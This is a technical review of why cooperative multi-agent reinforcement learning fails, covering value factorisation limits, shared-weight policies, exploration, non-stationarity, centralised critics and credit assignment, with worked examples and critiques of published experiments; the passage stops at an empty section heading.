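A hyperparameter search compares only policies the architecture can express. If none of those policies cooperates, no learning rate or training length will help. The limits come from what each agent's network receives as input, which weights the agents share, and how the method combines individual values into a team value.

You can check this on paper by writing down one joint policy that cooperates and asking whether the architecture could produce it. For example, two agents that share all their weights and receive the same input always have the same action probabilities, so they cannot reliably take different actions.

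One way to test whether the architecture can express cooperation is to record a scripted team that cooperates and train the real team's networks to imitate it by supervised learning, with the same inputs and weight sharing as before. Imitation involves no exploration and no changing teammates. If the imitating team gets nearly as much reward as the scripted team, the architecture can express cooperation and the problem is elsewhere. If it fails even with a larger network and more data, the inputs or the weight sharing are probably too restrictive for that policy. The architecture might still allow a different cooperative policy, so more than one script is worth trying.

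### Payoffs that individual values cannot fit

In the two-agent permutation game, each agent chooses action 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. VDN would need individual values that add up to these payoffs:

- Q₁(1) + Q₂(1) = 0
- Q₁(1) + Q₂(2) = 1
- Q₁(2) + Q₂(1) = 1
- Q₁(2) + Q₂(2) = 0

Adding the top and bottom equations gives 0, and adding the middle two gives 2. Both sums contain the same four terms, so no solution exists. If the training data contain all four joint actions equally often, the closest fit assigns each one a value of 0.5, and neither agent has a reason to prefer either action.

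QMIX's mixing network can fit some payoffs that a sum of individual values cannot. Suppose the team earns 1 if both agents choose action 2 and 0 otherwise. Each agent can value action 1 at 0 and action 2 at 1, and the mixing network can return the smaller of the two values. This satisfies QMIX's constraint that the team value never falls when an individual value rises.

The permutation game breaks that rule. If agent 1 values action 1 at least as highly as action 2, then QMIX must value the joint action (1, 1) at least as highly as (2, 1), but the true payoffs are 0 and 1. If agent 1 prefers action 2, the same problem arises with (2, 2) and (1, 2). The general test is to list the payoffs of all joint actions in one situation and check whether an agent's better action depends on what its partner does at that moment. If it does, monotonic mixing cannot fit the payoffs.

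Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a broader result that covers every method, including the more flexible QPLEX, in which the best joint actions are exactly the combinations of the agents' individually best actions. When they fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the game's payoffs, none reached zero error. The broader proof requires this match to be exact. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the individually best actions form one of the best joint actions, and the permutation game can satisfy that looser condition. The arguments above against VDN and QMIX hold under either condition.

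However, a method can estimate some payoffs wrongly and still choose the best actions. Suppose agent 1 values action 1 at 0.5 and action 2 at −0.5, and agent 2 has the opposite values. The sums of their values are then correct for three of the four joint actions, and the agents' preferred actions earn the full reward of 1. Light exploration does not change these preferences, because if each agent takes its preferred action 90% of the time, its partner earns 0.9 on average by keeping its own preferred action and 0.1 by switching. So VDN and QMIX can learn to play this game even though they cannot learn the whole payoff table.

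Fu and colleagues also tested a longer task, Bridge, in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. The best possible return was −0.48. Policy-gradient agents reached this return when they had separate networks or labels identifying each agent, while QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. With only three seeds and standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.30, some of the QMIX and QPLEX runs may have done much better than these averages. The results fit the theory but do not show that value decomposition must fail at this task.

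Monotonic mixing can do more harm when cooperation is risky. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 12 if both choose A, loses 12 if only one does, and otherwise gets 0. QMIX estimated the payoff for both choosing A at −12 and preferred the joint actions worth 0. Once the restriction on the mixing network was removed and the agents mostly took their preferred actions but sometimes explored others, the method learned all nine payoffs correctly and chose A.

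Removing this restriction and retraining is therefore a useful test when the payoffs fail the check on paper. The proof behind the method assumes a single best joint action, so it does not cover the permutation game, which has two. The unrestricted version also outperformed QMIX on several StarCraft and football tasks, but in those tests it had a different learning target and a curiosity bonus, so the mixing network may not explain the whole improvement.

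### Identical agents and the lane-choice game

*Position* (Lee, Sathish and colleagues, October 2026; unrelated to the 2024 critique of benchmarking with the same short title) illustrates a limit on policies with a lane-choice game. N agents each choose one of N lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the shared reward, and each agent in a crowded lane subtracts c.

With two agents, the best return is 2. Suppose both use the same policy, see the same thing and choose lane 1 with probability p. They end up in different lanes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. At p = 0.5 they earn 2 half the time and lose 2c the other half, for an average of 1 − c. Training cannot improve on this while the agents remain identical. If they always take their most likely action, they do worse, because they collide every time and lose 2c.

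The problem is worse in larger teams. When every agent chooses at random, the share of agents that collide rises from 50% with two agents towards 63% as the team grows.

Giving the shared network each agent's number as an extra input removes this limit, because the network can then learn to send agent 1 to lane 1 and agent 2 to lane 2. Separate networks also work, because their initial weights differ. If agent 1 initially chooses lane 1 55% of the time, agent 2 earns 0.2(1 + c) more on average in lane 2 than in lane 1, so training pushes it towards lane 2. This makes lane 1 better for agent 1, and the initial difference grows until each agent keeps to its own lane.

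Agents with shared weights are not always identical in this sense. In Simple Spread they start in different places, so one network can send them to different landmarks. In a longer episode, agents with memory can also choose lanes at random until each is alone in its lane, and then stay there. This takes two agents two steps on average. Checking whether the agents ever receive different inputs can therefore help before blaming shared weights.

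Lee, Sathish and colleagues accept that labels or fixed roles solve the one-step game, but they are more concerned with teams in which the right assignment changes and no agent can observe the change. In their example, four agents need new lanes every 25 steps. Fixed roles soon become out of date, and neither labels nor separate networks give the agents information about the new assignment. The agents need to receive that information while they are acting, for example from a coordinator that can see the whole system.

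### Sharing weights while keeping distinct roles

Agents whose architecture can represent different roles may still fail to learn them. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman et al., 2024) showed this with two games. In the Specialisation Game, an agent earns 1 if nobody else chooses its action and 1/k if k agents choose it. In the Synchronisation Game, every agent earns 1 if all choose the same action and less otherwise. The agents saw everyone's previous actions and learned with a basic policy-gradient method. The table shows the average reward over ten seeds.

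| Game and number of agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation, 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation, 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation, 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation, 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation, 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Synchronisation, 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the Specialisation Game, the unlabelled agents earned what they would get by all choosing the same action. Labels made the full reward of 1 possible, but the labelled agents still earned far less. In a one-step version, where the agents had no past actions to observe, labels were enough for the agents to earn near-optimal rewards.

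Tessera and colleagues blame the way one network processes labels and observations together. When two agents see the same thing but need different actions, their updates can push the shared weights in opposite directions. They measured this with the cosine similarity between the agents' gradients, which is negative when the gradients conflict. The similarity was negative when the network received both the label and the observation, but close to zero when it received only the label. Agents given only the label also earned more reward.

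To remedy this, HyperMARL adds a second network, called a hypernetwork, that generates the weights of each agent's policy from the agent's label or a learned code for the agent. The observation goes only into the generated policy. In Dispersion, where four agents have to collect different pieces of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while ordinary sharing with labels struggled. Enlarging the ordinary shared network to the same number of parameters did not close the gap. HyperMARL did worse when the hypernetwork also received observations, which suggests that keeping the two inputs apart matters. HyperMARL also performed about as well as ordinary sharing on StarCraft-like tasks in which agents do well by behaving similarly.

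Conflicting updates may not be the whole explanation, so removing the conflict may not always be enough. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied tasks with distinct phases and found that a single policy got worse as it had to learn more behaviours, even with more parameters. As the number of phases rose from 2 to 20, the cosine similarity of the gradients fell from 0.675 to 0.195. This is close to 1/√M for M phases, the value expected if the phases' gradients are unrelated rather than opposed. The behaviours then dilute each other's learning signals, and methods that remove conflicts between gradients did not close the gap. This evidence is indirect, because phases of a task are not the same as agents in a team.

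Other remedies share only part of the network. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) split each weight matrix into directions that all agents share and strengths that each agent adjusts for itself. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses roles that need to change during an episode by letting events trigger a change of behaviour, whereas HyperMARL assigns each agent its weights at the start. CASH generates new weights at every step, but the same paper suggests that this may make its policies too sensitive to small fluctuations.

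The simplest way to find the cause is to train and tune three versions: a shared network without labels, a shared network with labels, and separate networks. If labels restore cooperation, the shared network needed a way to tell the agents apart. If only separate networks restore it, the shared network probably had trouble learning several roles at once.

Shared weights also often beat separate networks, because each separate network learns from less data. On the StarCraft map MMM2, Fu and colleagues' agents won 91% of battles with shared weights and labels, 92% with shared weights alone and only 13% with separate networks. On 5m_vs_6m, they won 89%, 35% and 44%, respectively. So if separate networks fail, distinct roles may still be useful.

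### 900 agents sharing one network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shared network can also destroy cooperation when every agent should do the same thing. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 lattice whose opposite edges connect. At every step, each agent chose to cooperate or defect and played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Its reward was the average of the four payoffs:

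| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −D |
| Agent defects | 1 + D | 0 |

Weng and Lee varied D, which measures how harsh the payoffs are, from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent observed only its own and its neighbours' last actions. All agents shared one deep Q-network with 96 hidden units and one replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the network learns.

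The agents explored by choosing actions with probabilities that depended on the Q-values and a temperature, where a higher temperature made the choice more random. The temperature fell steadily during the 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee defined exploration strength as its average over the first half of this decline. They then switched off learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.10. They ran 30 seeds for each combination of exploration strength and D.

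Cooperation fell smoothly as either exploration or D increased. As exploration rose, the agents cooperated more than 55% of the time only at steadily milder payoffs. Populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed the same pattern.

Weng and Lee then varied five parts of the method at D = 0.25:

- **Network size:** larger networks cooperated more at low exploration, but all sizes ended at similarly low levels when exploration was strong.
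- **Replay buffer:** larger buffers also raised cooperation at low exploration without preventing the decline.
- **Discount factor:** changing it shifted cooperation when exploration was weak, but every value led to low cooperation when exploration was strong.
- **Loss function:** a loss less sensitive to large errors gave more cooperation than squared error at low exploration, but the decline remained.
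- **Optimiser:** AdamW did better than Adam at low exploration, and RMSprop did worse throughout.

These checks make it unlikely that a single bad setting is the cause, but they do not rule out that some combination of settings would work. The discussion also mentions different learning rates, but the list of sensitivity tests does not include them.

The pattern also depended on which agents played each other. Two other networks in which every agent had four neighbours gave nearly the same results as the lattice, but in a small-world network, which has some long-range links, cooperation was low at every exploration strength.

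As exploration increased, the average gap between the shared network's Q-values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, while the Q-values stayed bounded. Weng and Lee conclude that training was stable but that the network could no longer distinguish the two actions. They support this with a map of the network's internal activations, in which the states leading to cooperation became sparse and scattered.

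They also divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the harshness these groups could tolerate fell at first, then partly recovered at high exploration. In a second intervention, they added the current temperature, training progress, or both to each agent's observation. Temperature alone helped at low and moderate exploration but hurt at high exploration, and training progress alone helped only in a narrow range. With both, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

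### Is the shared representation to blame?

Weng and Lee show convincingly that stronger exploration reduced cooperation in their system. Their explanation, that a shared representation cannot sustain cooperation under exploration, is much less certain.

The network was large enough. Five yes-or-no observations give 32 possible states, so with two actions the agents needed only 64 Q-values, and 96 hidden units can represent any such table. Always cooperating is even simpler, because the network only has to give cooperation the higher value in every state. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out cooperation, and any failure must come from what the agents learned.

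The grouped networks are also weak evidence. They cooperated so much less to begin with that Weng and Lee had to set their threshold at 15% instead of 55%, so the partial recovery happened at a low level of cooperation. If sharing were the main obstacle, splitting the network should have raised cooperation overall. Cooperation was lower instead, perhaps because each network learned from a tenth of the data, or because sharing helps agents settle on the same action, as in the Synchronisation Game.

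The shrinking value gap does not identify the cause either. If the gap were near zero, the agents would choose almost at random and cooperate about half the time. For cooperation to fall well below half, defection must still have had a clearly higher value. At a temperature of 0.10, a gap of 0.1 in favour of defection gives 27% cooperation. Weng and Lee also report a check with "greedy" agents, but they set the temperature to 1, which makes the choices more random under their formula.

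Incentives could also explain the decline in cooperation. In a single round, defecting always yields D more than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. Weng and Lee reject this explanation because cooperation fell even when the payoffs stayed fixed. But the long-term reward for cooperating also depends on how neighbours respond, and exploration makes their responses less reliable.

A calculation for two agents shows how large this effect can be. Suppose both follow the Pavlov rule, which is to cooperate after a round in which they chose the same action and defect after a round in which they chose differently. An agent that defects once gains D immediately. Both then defect in the next round, which lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and then they cooperate again. Without exploration, cooperating is therefore better if D < γ.

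Now suppose that the partner takes the wrong action with probability ε. The agent's choice has less influence on the next round, and a round of intended cooperation is worth less. Cooperating is now better only if

D < γ(1 − 2ε)(1 − 2ε(1 + D))

With Weng and Lee's discount factor of 0.99, the highest D that allows cooperation is about 0.99 without exploration, 0.55 at ε = 0.1, 0.29 at ε = 0.2 and 0.13 at ε = 0.3. The limit falls as exploration rises, much as it did in their experiment, even though this calculation involves no neural network. Because it has only two agents and constant exploration, it can't establish that incentives caused the pattern in the experiment, but it shows that they could have.

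Experiments without neural networks support the same conclusion. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) trained two agents that shared one table of Q-values. The agents usually learned to cooperate when they had suitable starting values, low exploration and small learning steps. With the exploration rate ε at 0.2, they learned to cooperate in none of the 100 runs. Separately, a deep Q-network learned Pavlov, a cooperative strategy, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01, so high exploration early in training does not always prevent cooperation later.

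It is harder to explain why the added signals helped. Weng and Lee suggest that the same observation can mean different things at different stages of training, and that the signals help the network tell these stages apart. But their buffer held 90,000 experiences, and 900 agents each added one at every step, so it covered only about the last 100 of 95,000 steps and mixed very little old experience with new. The improvement from the signals does not show that sharing one network caused the original decline.

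Three further experiments would help to separate these explanations:

1. Replace the network with a shared table of 64 Q-values. If cooperation declines in the same way, the neural network's representation is not needed to explain it.
2. Train one new agent against the other 899, frozen but still exploring, to see whether defecting is its best reply.
3. Share the payoffs equally within each pairing. Each act of cooperation then raises both agents' rewards by 0.5, so the original incentives cannot explain any collapse that remains under strong exploration.

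## Test for non-stationarity

Teammates that learn at the same time change the environment each agent faces. If P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the task's own transition probability, agent i experiences

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the teammates' actions, and π₋ᵢ is the probability that they choose it. *MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula and a matching one for the reward. The formula assumes that every agent sees the state. When an agent has only a partial view, a change in its teammates' policies also changes which states are likely after a given history.

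Suppose two robots each choose between pushing a heavy box and fetching a parcel. Each parcel earns the team 1. The box earns 3, but it moves only if both robots push. If one robot's teammate pushes 20% of the time, the robot's own push moves the box with probability 0.2. When a large update raises the teammate's rate to 80%, that probability rises to 0.8, although the task is the same. The robot's best action also changes from fetching to pushing. Before the update, pushing earns the team 1.4 on average and fetching earns 1.8. Afterwards, pushing earns 2.6 and fetching earns 1.2.

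### How changing teammates disrupt learning

A Q-learning agent with a replay buffer continues to learn from its teammates' old behaviour. If 80% of the robot's stored transitions for each action predate the update, it learns as if its teammate pushed 32% of the time. It then values pushing at 1.64 and fetching at 1.68, so it keeps fetching.

Su and colleagues show that the error in a Q-learning target is at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) × r_max × D, where r_max is the largest reward and D measures how far the teammates' current policies are from the average policy behind the stored data. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 101, so the bound allows a large error after a small change in policy, though actual errors may be much smaller.

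Policy-gradient methods such as PPO discard their data after each round of updates, which avoids most of this problem. But each agent computes its update for its teammates' current policies, and then all the policies change together. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan et al., 2023) gives an example in which these simultaneous changes prevent convergence. Three agents each see a noisy reading of a number and multiply it by a gain K, and the team wants the average of the three results to be close to the number. With the paper's noise levels, agent 1's best gain is 2 − ⅔(K₂ + K₃), where K₂ and K₃ are the other agents' gains, and the team does best when all three gains are 6/7.

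If all three agents start at 0 and repeatedly switch to their best replies together, their gains go to 2, −0.67, 2.89, −1.85 and so on, in growing swings. If they take turns, the gains converge. The swings come from the size of the steps. When the agents still update together but move only halfway to their best replies, the gains go to 1, 0.83 and 0.86, and settle. With a shared reward, exact gradients and small enough steps, simultaneous updates are gradient ascent on the team's return. Simultaneous learning does harm when steps are large, data are old or value estimates lag behind the policies.

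### Interventions and what they predict

Each of these interventions reduces non-stationarity, but most of them change something else as well.

| Intervention | Prediction if non-stationarity is to blame | Other possible reason for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all but one agent | The learner finds a cooperative reply that it missed while its teammates were learning | Competent teammates spare it the search for a joint habit |
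| Alternate the learners | The return rises and swings less, with equal data and updates | The team may reach a different equilibrium by luck |
| Slow the teammates' learning rates | Unequal rates beat the best equal rate | There are more settings to tune |
| Label replayed data by training stage | Q-learning improves, especially with a long buffer | The label reveals how much teammates explore |
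| Give the critic the joint action | Value estimates become more accurate and the return rises | The critic learns more about the task itself |

Freezing the teammates' policies is a useful test only if those teammates already cooperate. The best response to a robot that always fetches is to fetch, so freezing the members of a failed team reveals little about whether non-stationarity caused the failure. Better teammates can come from a script or from a training run whose seed led to cooperation.

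If the learner then succeeds, a second comparison can show whether its teammates' changing policies were the obstacle. One new agent trains with the final policies from a successful run, and another trains with teammates that first step through that run's saved checkpoints. Both agents get the same number of episodes with the final policies. If only the agent with unchanging teammates learns to cooperate, the earlier changes did lasting harm to the other agent's learning.

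Alternation is the better test for a team that has to learn from scratch. In Su and colleagues' MA2QL, agents take turns at Q-learning while the others keep their policies fixed. Each agent makes more updates during its turn, so its total is the same as in IQL. On a small random game with 30 states and three agents, IQL took about 2,000 steps to converge, while MA2QL took fewer than 100 and reached a higher, near-optimal return.

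The advantage also appeared in larger tasks, each run with five seeds. In a five-agent Simple Spread with sparse rewards, IQL learned faster at first, but the alternating agents finished ahead. Both methods won every battle on an easy StarCraft map, but alternation did better on two harder maps. The alternating agents still kept old data in their buffers, so taking turns reduced non-stationarity but did not remove it.

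Su and colleagues prove that agents that take turns learning reach a Nash equilibrium if each learns a nearly optimal reply during its turn and has a single best action in every state. But that equilibrium may be poor. If both robots start by fetching, neither gains by pushing alone, so they keep getting a return of 2 when they could get 3. A team that still fails under well-tuned alternation therefore probably has another problem, such as poor exploration.

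Nekoei and colleagues let one agent learn quickly while the others learned slowly, and regularly switched which agent learned quickly. Across 12 tasks, this raised IPPO's mean normalised return from 0.534 to 0.599 and IQL's from 0.363 to 0.404. Freezing the slower agents sometimes beat IQL, as in Simple Tag, but in almost all tasks it did worse than letting them learn slowly.

The improvement is modest, and part of it may come from tuning, since the new method has three settings to tune and the old one has only one. When both Q-learning methods got 50 tuning trials, the multi-speed version did better on 7 of 10 tasks. Multi-speed IPPO closed 58% of the gap to the best centralised-critic method on the StarCraft maps, but only 16% on the particle tasks. Something other than simultaneous learning probably causes much of the remaining gap.

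### Labelling old experience

The labels come from *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues. They added the training iteration and the current exploration rate to each agent's observation. This "fingerprint" lets the network learn different values for the same situation at different stages of training. They also tried importance sampling, which gives a stored transition more weight if the teammates would still be likely to take the same actions under their current policies.

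In StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five marines, fingerprints greatly improved the performance of networks without memory, while importance sampling helped only slightly. As exploration fell, most of the importance weights became tiny, so few stored transitions still contributed much to learning.

Recurrent networks gained less, and in the smaller battle neither method helped them. Foerster and colleagues found that a linear model could predict the exploration rate fairly well from a recurrent network's hidden state. Such a network can infer from its allies' erratic movements that the data come from early in training. If the network has memory, then, a fingerprint that brings no improvement does not rule out non-stationarity.

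Old data also helped more than they hurt in these battles, since plain replay beat no replay in every setting. Learning only from the latest episode made the agents overfit to their current behaviour. An improvement from labels doesn't always mean that old data were the problem. In Weng and Lee's experiment with 900 agents, similar labels helped even though the buffer held almost no old data.

### MADDPG's centralised critic

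In 2017, Lowe and colleagues proposed handling changes in teammates' policies by giving the critic every agent's actions. Once all the actions are known, the probability of the next state doesn't depend on the policies that produced them, so a stored transition remains a correct example of how the task works even after those policies change.

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method in which a critic guides a policy that outputs one definite action. It trains as follows:

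1. Each agent acts on its own observation, with some noise added for exploration. The buffer stores all agents' observations, actions, rewards and next observations.
2. For a batch of stored transitions, slowly updated copies of all the policies choose the next actions a′₁, …, a′ₙ.
3. Agent i's target is y = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), where x′ contains all the next observations and Q′ᵢ is a slowly updated copy of its critic.
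4. Training moves the critic's estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) towards y.
5. To improve agent i's policy, the algorithm replaces the agent's stored action with the one its policy would choose now. It then adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
6. The slow copies move 1% of the way towards the current networks.

The method only partly removes non-stationarity. The correct value of a joint action still changes when teammates' later behaviour changes. In step 5, the teammates' actions come from the buffer, so the policy learns to respond to their old behaviour.

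On the communication task, Speaker-Listener, the listener trained with MADDPG reached the target in 84.0% of episodes after 25,000 training episodes. The listener trained with independent DDPG reached it in 32.0%, about the rate expected from picking one of the three landmarks at random. Its average distance from the target was 0.456, compared with 0.133 for MADDPG. Four other independent methods reached the target in 14% to 25% of episodes.

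The differences were smaller in two other tasks. In a two-agent version of Simple Spread, MADDPG agents ended slightly closer to the landmarks and had almost half as many collisions. In predator-prey, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. Each of these tasks had three seeds, compared with ten for communication.

OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) describes how independent learners failed on the communication task. When a speaker sent inconsistent messages, the listener often learned to set all the weights on those messages to zero. The speaker's choice of message then had no effect on the reward, so the speaker could not learn which message was right. Forcing the listener to use the messages did not help the speaker work out what to say.

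A changing speaker may start this failure, but it can continue after the speaker stops changing. If the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, neither agent gains by changing alone. Freezing one agent at a time can test the other separately. A listener paired with a consistent, frozen speaker should learn to follow it. A speaker paired with a frozen listener that ignores it cannot learn anything useful, even though its environment is stable.

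MADDPG's success does not prove that non-stationarity caused the original failure, because the listener's critic also sees the goal's colour. The listener cannot see this colour, so the critic can judge the listener's movements much more accurately. Lowe and colleagues also report that ordinary policy-gradient methods could learn simpler versions of the task, in which the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in one step, or the agents and landmarks started in fixed, evenly spaced positions. The speaker and listener were still learning together in these versions, so non-stationarity alone was not enough to make learning fail.

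### Evidence against a general explanation

Independent PPO is the most obvious counterexample, since it often does as well as methods with joint critics. Its clipping may be the reason. Nekoei and colleagues cite a proof that independent PPO can improve the team's return steadily if the combined change in all policies stays small enough. If clipping protects the team, loosening it should hurt performance more when all agents learn than when one agent learns with frozen teammates.

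A joint critic also helps less than it seems to. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove that joint and local critics give an agent's policy the same expected gradient once the critics have learned the correct values. The policy doesn't take the teammate's current action as input, so its expected update averages over the teammate's possible actions with either critic.

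In the Climbing game, for example, each agent has three actions. If both agents choose at random, agent 1's best action gives a reward of 11, −30 or 0, depending on its partner's action. A joint critic learns all three values, but the agent's updates average them to −6.3. A local critic learns that average directly. The safe action averages 3.7, so updates from either critic make the agent choose it more often. In 50 runs per method, both methods settled on the safe joint action.

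Lyu and colleagues also prove that a joint critic makes the gradient at least as variable as a local one does. Suppose an action earns 3 or 0 depending on what a random partner does. A local critic's estimate is 1.5 every time, whereas a joint critic's is 3 in some updates and 0 in others. In practice, though, a joint critic's values are easier to learn and adapt faster when policies change.

In their experiments, the two kinds of critic performed similarly on most tasks, including StarCraft. The joint critic did worse on Dec-Tiger, in which two agents should listen for a tiger before opening a door together. Agents with a joint critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the joint critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

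Those critics received the agents' histories, but many popular methods give the critic the true state instead. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) report in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can introduce bias. In Dec-Tiger, the state is the tiger's location, which stays the same whether or not the agents have listened. A critic given only the state therefore cannot tell whether the agents have listened, and may undervalue listening. The paper recommends giving the critic both histories and state, which removes the bias but can increase the variance further. It found no significant differences on most benchmarks, many of which hide little information from the agents.

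If a team starts to cooperate when given a joint critic, better value estimates probably helped. Non-stationarity may still be present if the team keeps failing, because the policies keep changing and the joint critic's extra variance can cancel its benefit.

### What the hardness theorem covers

In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked whether there is an efficient algorithm that all agents can run independently with little regret for each. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single policy against the same opponents. An algorithm is "no-regret" if the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

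In games with a single state, such algorithms exist and are fast. Foster and colleagues prove that they do not exist for Markov games in general:

- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm works, even if it knows the game. This assumes that a class of problems called PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria, has no polynomial-time solution.
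- With three players, the same holds for policies that can use the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption.
- If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players. This result needs no assumption about PPAD.

The theorems hold even when one central algorithm controls all the players, so the difficulty does not come from agents learning separately. They therefore do not prove that non-stationarity defeats independent learners.

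The theorems also concern games in which players can have different rewards. If a small team shares its reward, sees the full state and knows the task, a planner can compute the best joint policy by working backwards from the last step. No agent could then get more reward by deviating, so every agent has zero regret. The computational results therefore do not apply to such teams. They are also worst-case results, so they are little help in predicting whether a particular team will fail.

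Foster and colleagues note, however, that efficient independent learning is possible if regret counts only deviations to policies that depend on the current state. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) shows that independent Q-learners can reach equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, where a series of single-agent improvements can always lead to an equilibrium. This class includes fully observed teams with a shared reward. The agents keep each policy for a while before changing it, which gives the others time to learn, but they don't need to coordinate when they switch.

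### When partner noise ends cooperation

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) studies how a partner's unpredictable actions can undo cooperation that agents have already learned. Its main example is a stag hunt in which two hunters get 5 each, a lone hunter gets −5, and an agent that plays safe always gets 2. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting yields 10q − 5 on average, which is more than 2 only when q is above 0.7. So if exploration makes a partner that would otherwise hunt play safe in more than 30% of rounds, playing safe is the better choice. If both agents adapt to this, each hunts less often, which gives the other more reason to stop hunting.

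Risk aversion makes hunting even less attractive because only hunting has an uncertain payoff. If an agent subtracts half the standard deviation of an action's payoff from its average, the safe option is still worth 2 but hunting is worth less. The partner must now hunt about 87% of the time to make hunting worthwhile. The paper's approximate formula gives only 72% because it divides the increase by the payoff spread of 10, which does not follow from the paper's definitions.

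Ganguly and colleagues therefore propose to leave the payoffs unchanged and shrink the updates for hunting when the partner is unpredictable. They say this lowers the 0.7 threshold. However, if the agent measures each payoff against its true average return, shrinking these updates changes how fast it learns but not which action it comes to prefer. The threshold could shift only if the agent's baseline were inaccurate.

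The experiments are inconclusive. Over 3,000 episodes, the proposed method hunted almost always and ordinary PPO about 63% of the time, but their partner acted at random and never learned. If the partner chose each action with equal probability, the best reply under the payoffs above would be to play safe. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a positive or negative risk setting means "risk-averse". In a separate test with 40% partner noise, risk-averse agents fell to about 50% cooperation, while risk-neutral ones stayed above 90%. This result supports the warning about risk aversion but conflicts with the claim that ordinary learners collapse.

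The threshold argument applies to any choice between a safe action and a risky joint one, and cooperation is more fragile in larger teams. If hunting needs all five members of a team, each of the other four must hunt more than 91% of the time to keep the chance of success above 0.7. The claim that collapse is irreversible applies much less widely. These games have two players and a single state, so an agent cannot watch its partner approach before committing, as it could in a predator-prey task. Exploration also usually falls during training, and hunting becomes worthwhile again if the partner becomes reliable again.

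Noise is also different from non-stationarity. A partner that plays safe in 40% of rounds throughout training is noisy, but its policy does not change. You can separate the two by freezing a set of cooperative teammates and training the remaining agent twice, once with the teammates exploring and once without. If the agent cooperates only when they don't explore, noise is enough to explain the failure, and having agents take turns learning will not fix it while the waiting agents continue to explore.

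## Test for poor credit assignment

Even if its teammates never change, an agent with a shared reward cannot see how much of that reward it earned. It has to work out which agent's actions led to the reward and when those actions happened. A warehouse robot working alone has only the problem of timing. If the reward comes on delivery, the robot has to learn that picking up the right shelf forty steps earlier mattered. In a team, it also has to learn which deliveries it helped bring about.

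### How much noise teammates add

Suppose each of N agents independently chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team's reward is the sum of their choices. Choosing 1 instead of 0 always raises the reward by 1, but each agent receives only the total. One teammate's choice has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the teammates' combined choices add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5√(N − 1). This is 1.5 for a team of ten and about 5 for a team of a hundred.

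To find the better action, an agent can try each one n times and compare the average rewards. In a team of N agents, the standard error of the difference is √((N − 1)/(2n)). The true difference is 1, which equals two standard errors when n = 2(N − 1). An agent therefore needs 18 samples of each action in a team of ten and 198 in a team of a hundred.

The number of samples needed grows only in proportion to team size, and all the agents can learn from the same episodes. A hundred agents need about 400 episodes in total, which is slow but feasible. The noise also shrinks as teammates settle on their choices.

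Delay worsens the problem in the same way. If the agents act at each of T steps, and an agent judges its first action by the whole undiscounted return, it needs 2(NT − 1) samples of each action. Over 25 steps, that is 48 samples for a lone agent and 498 for one in a team of ten.

To test whether timing is the problem, the experimenter can reward the whole team earlier, for example when any robot picks up a requested shelf. Extra rewards can change which policy is best, but adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step does not. Φ scores how promising a state is and is set to zero at the end of the episode. Over an episode, these terms cancel except for the starting score, which no action can change. To test whether the agents are confusing their own contributions with their teammates', the experimenter keeps the original reward timing and gives each agent credit for its own contribution.

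### The claim about gradient directions

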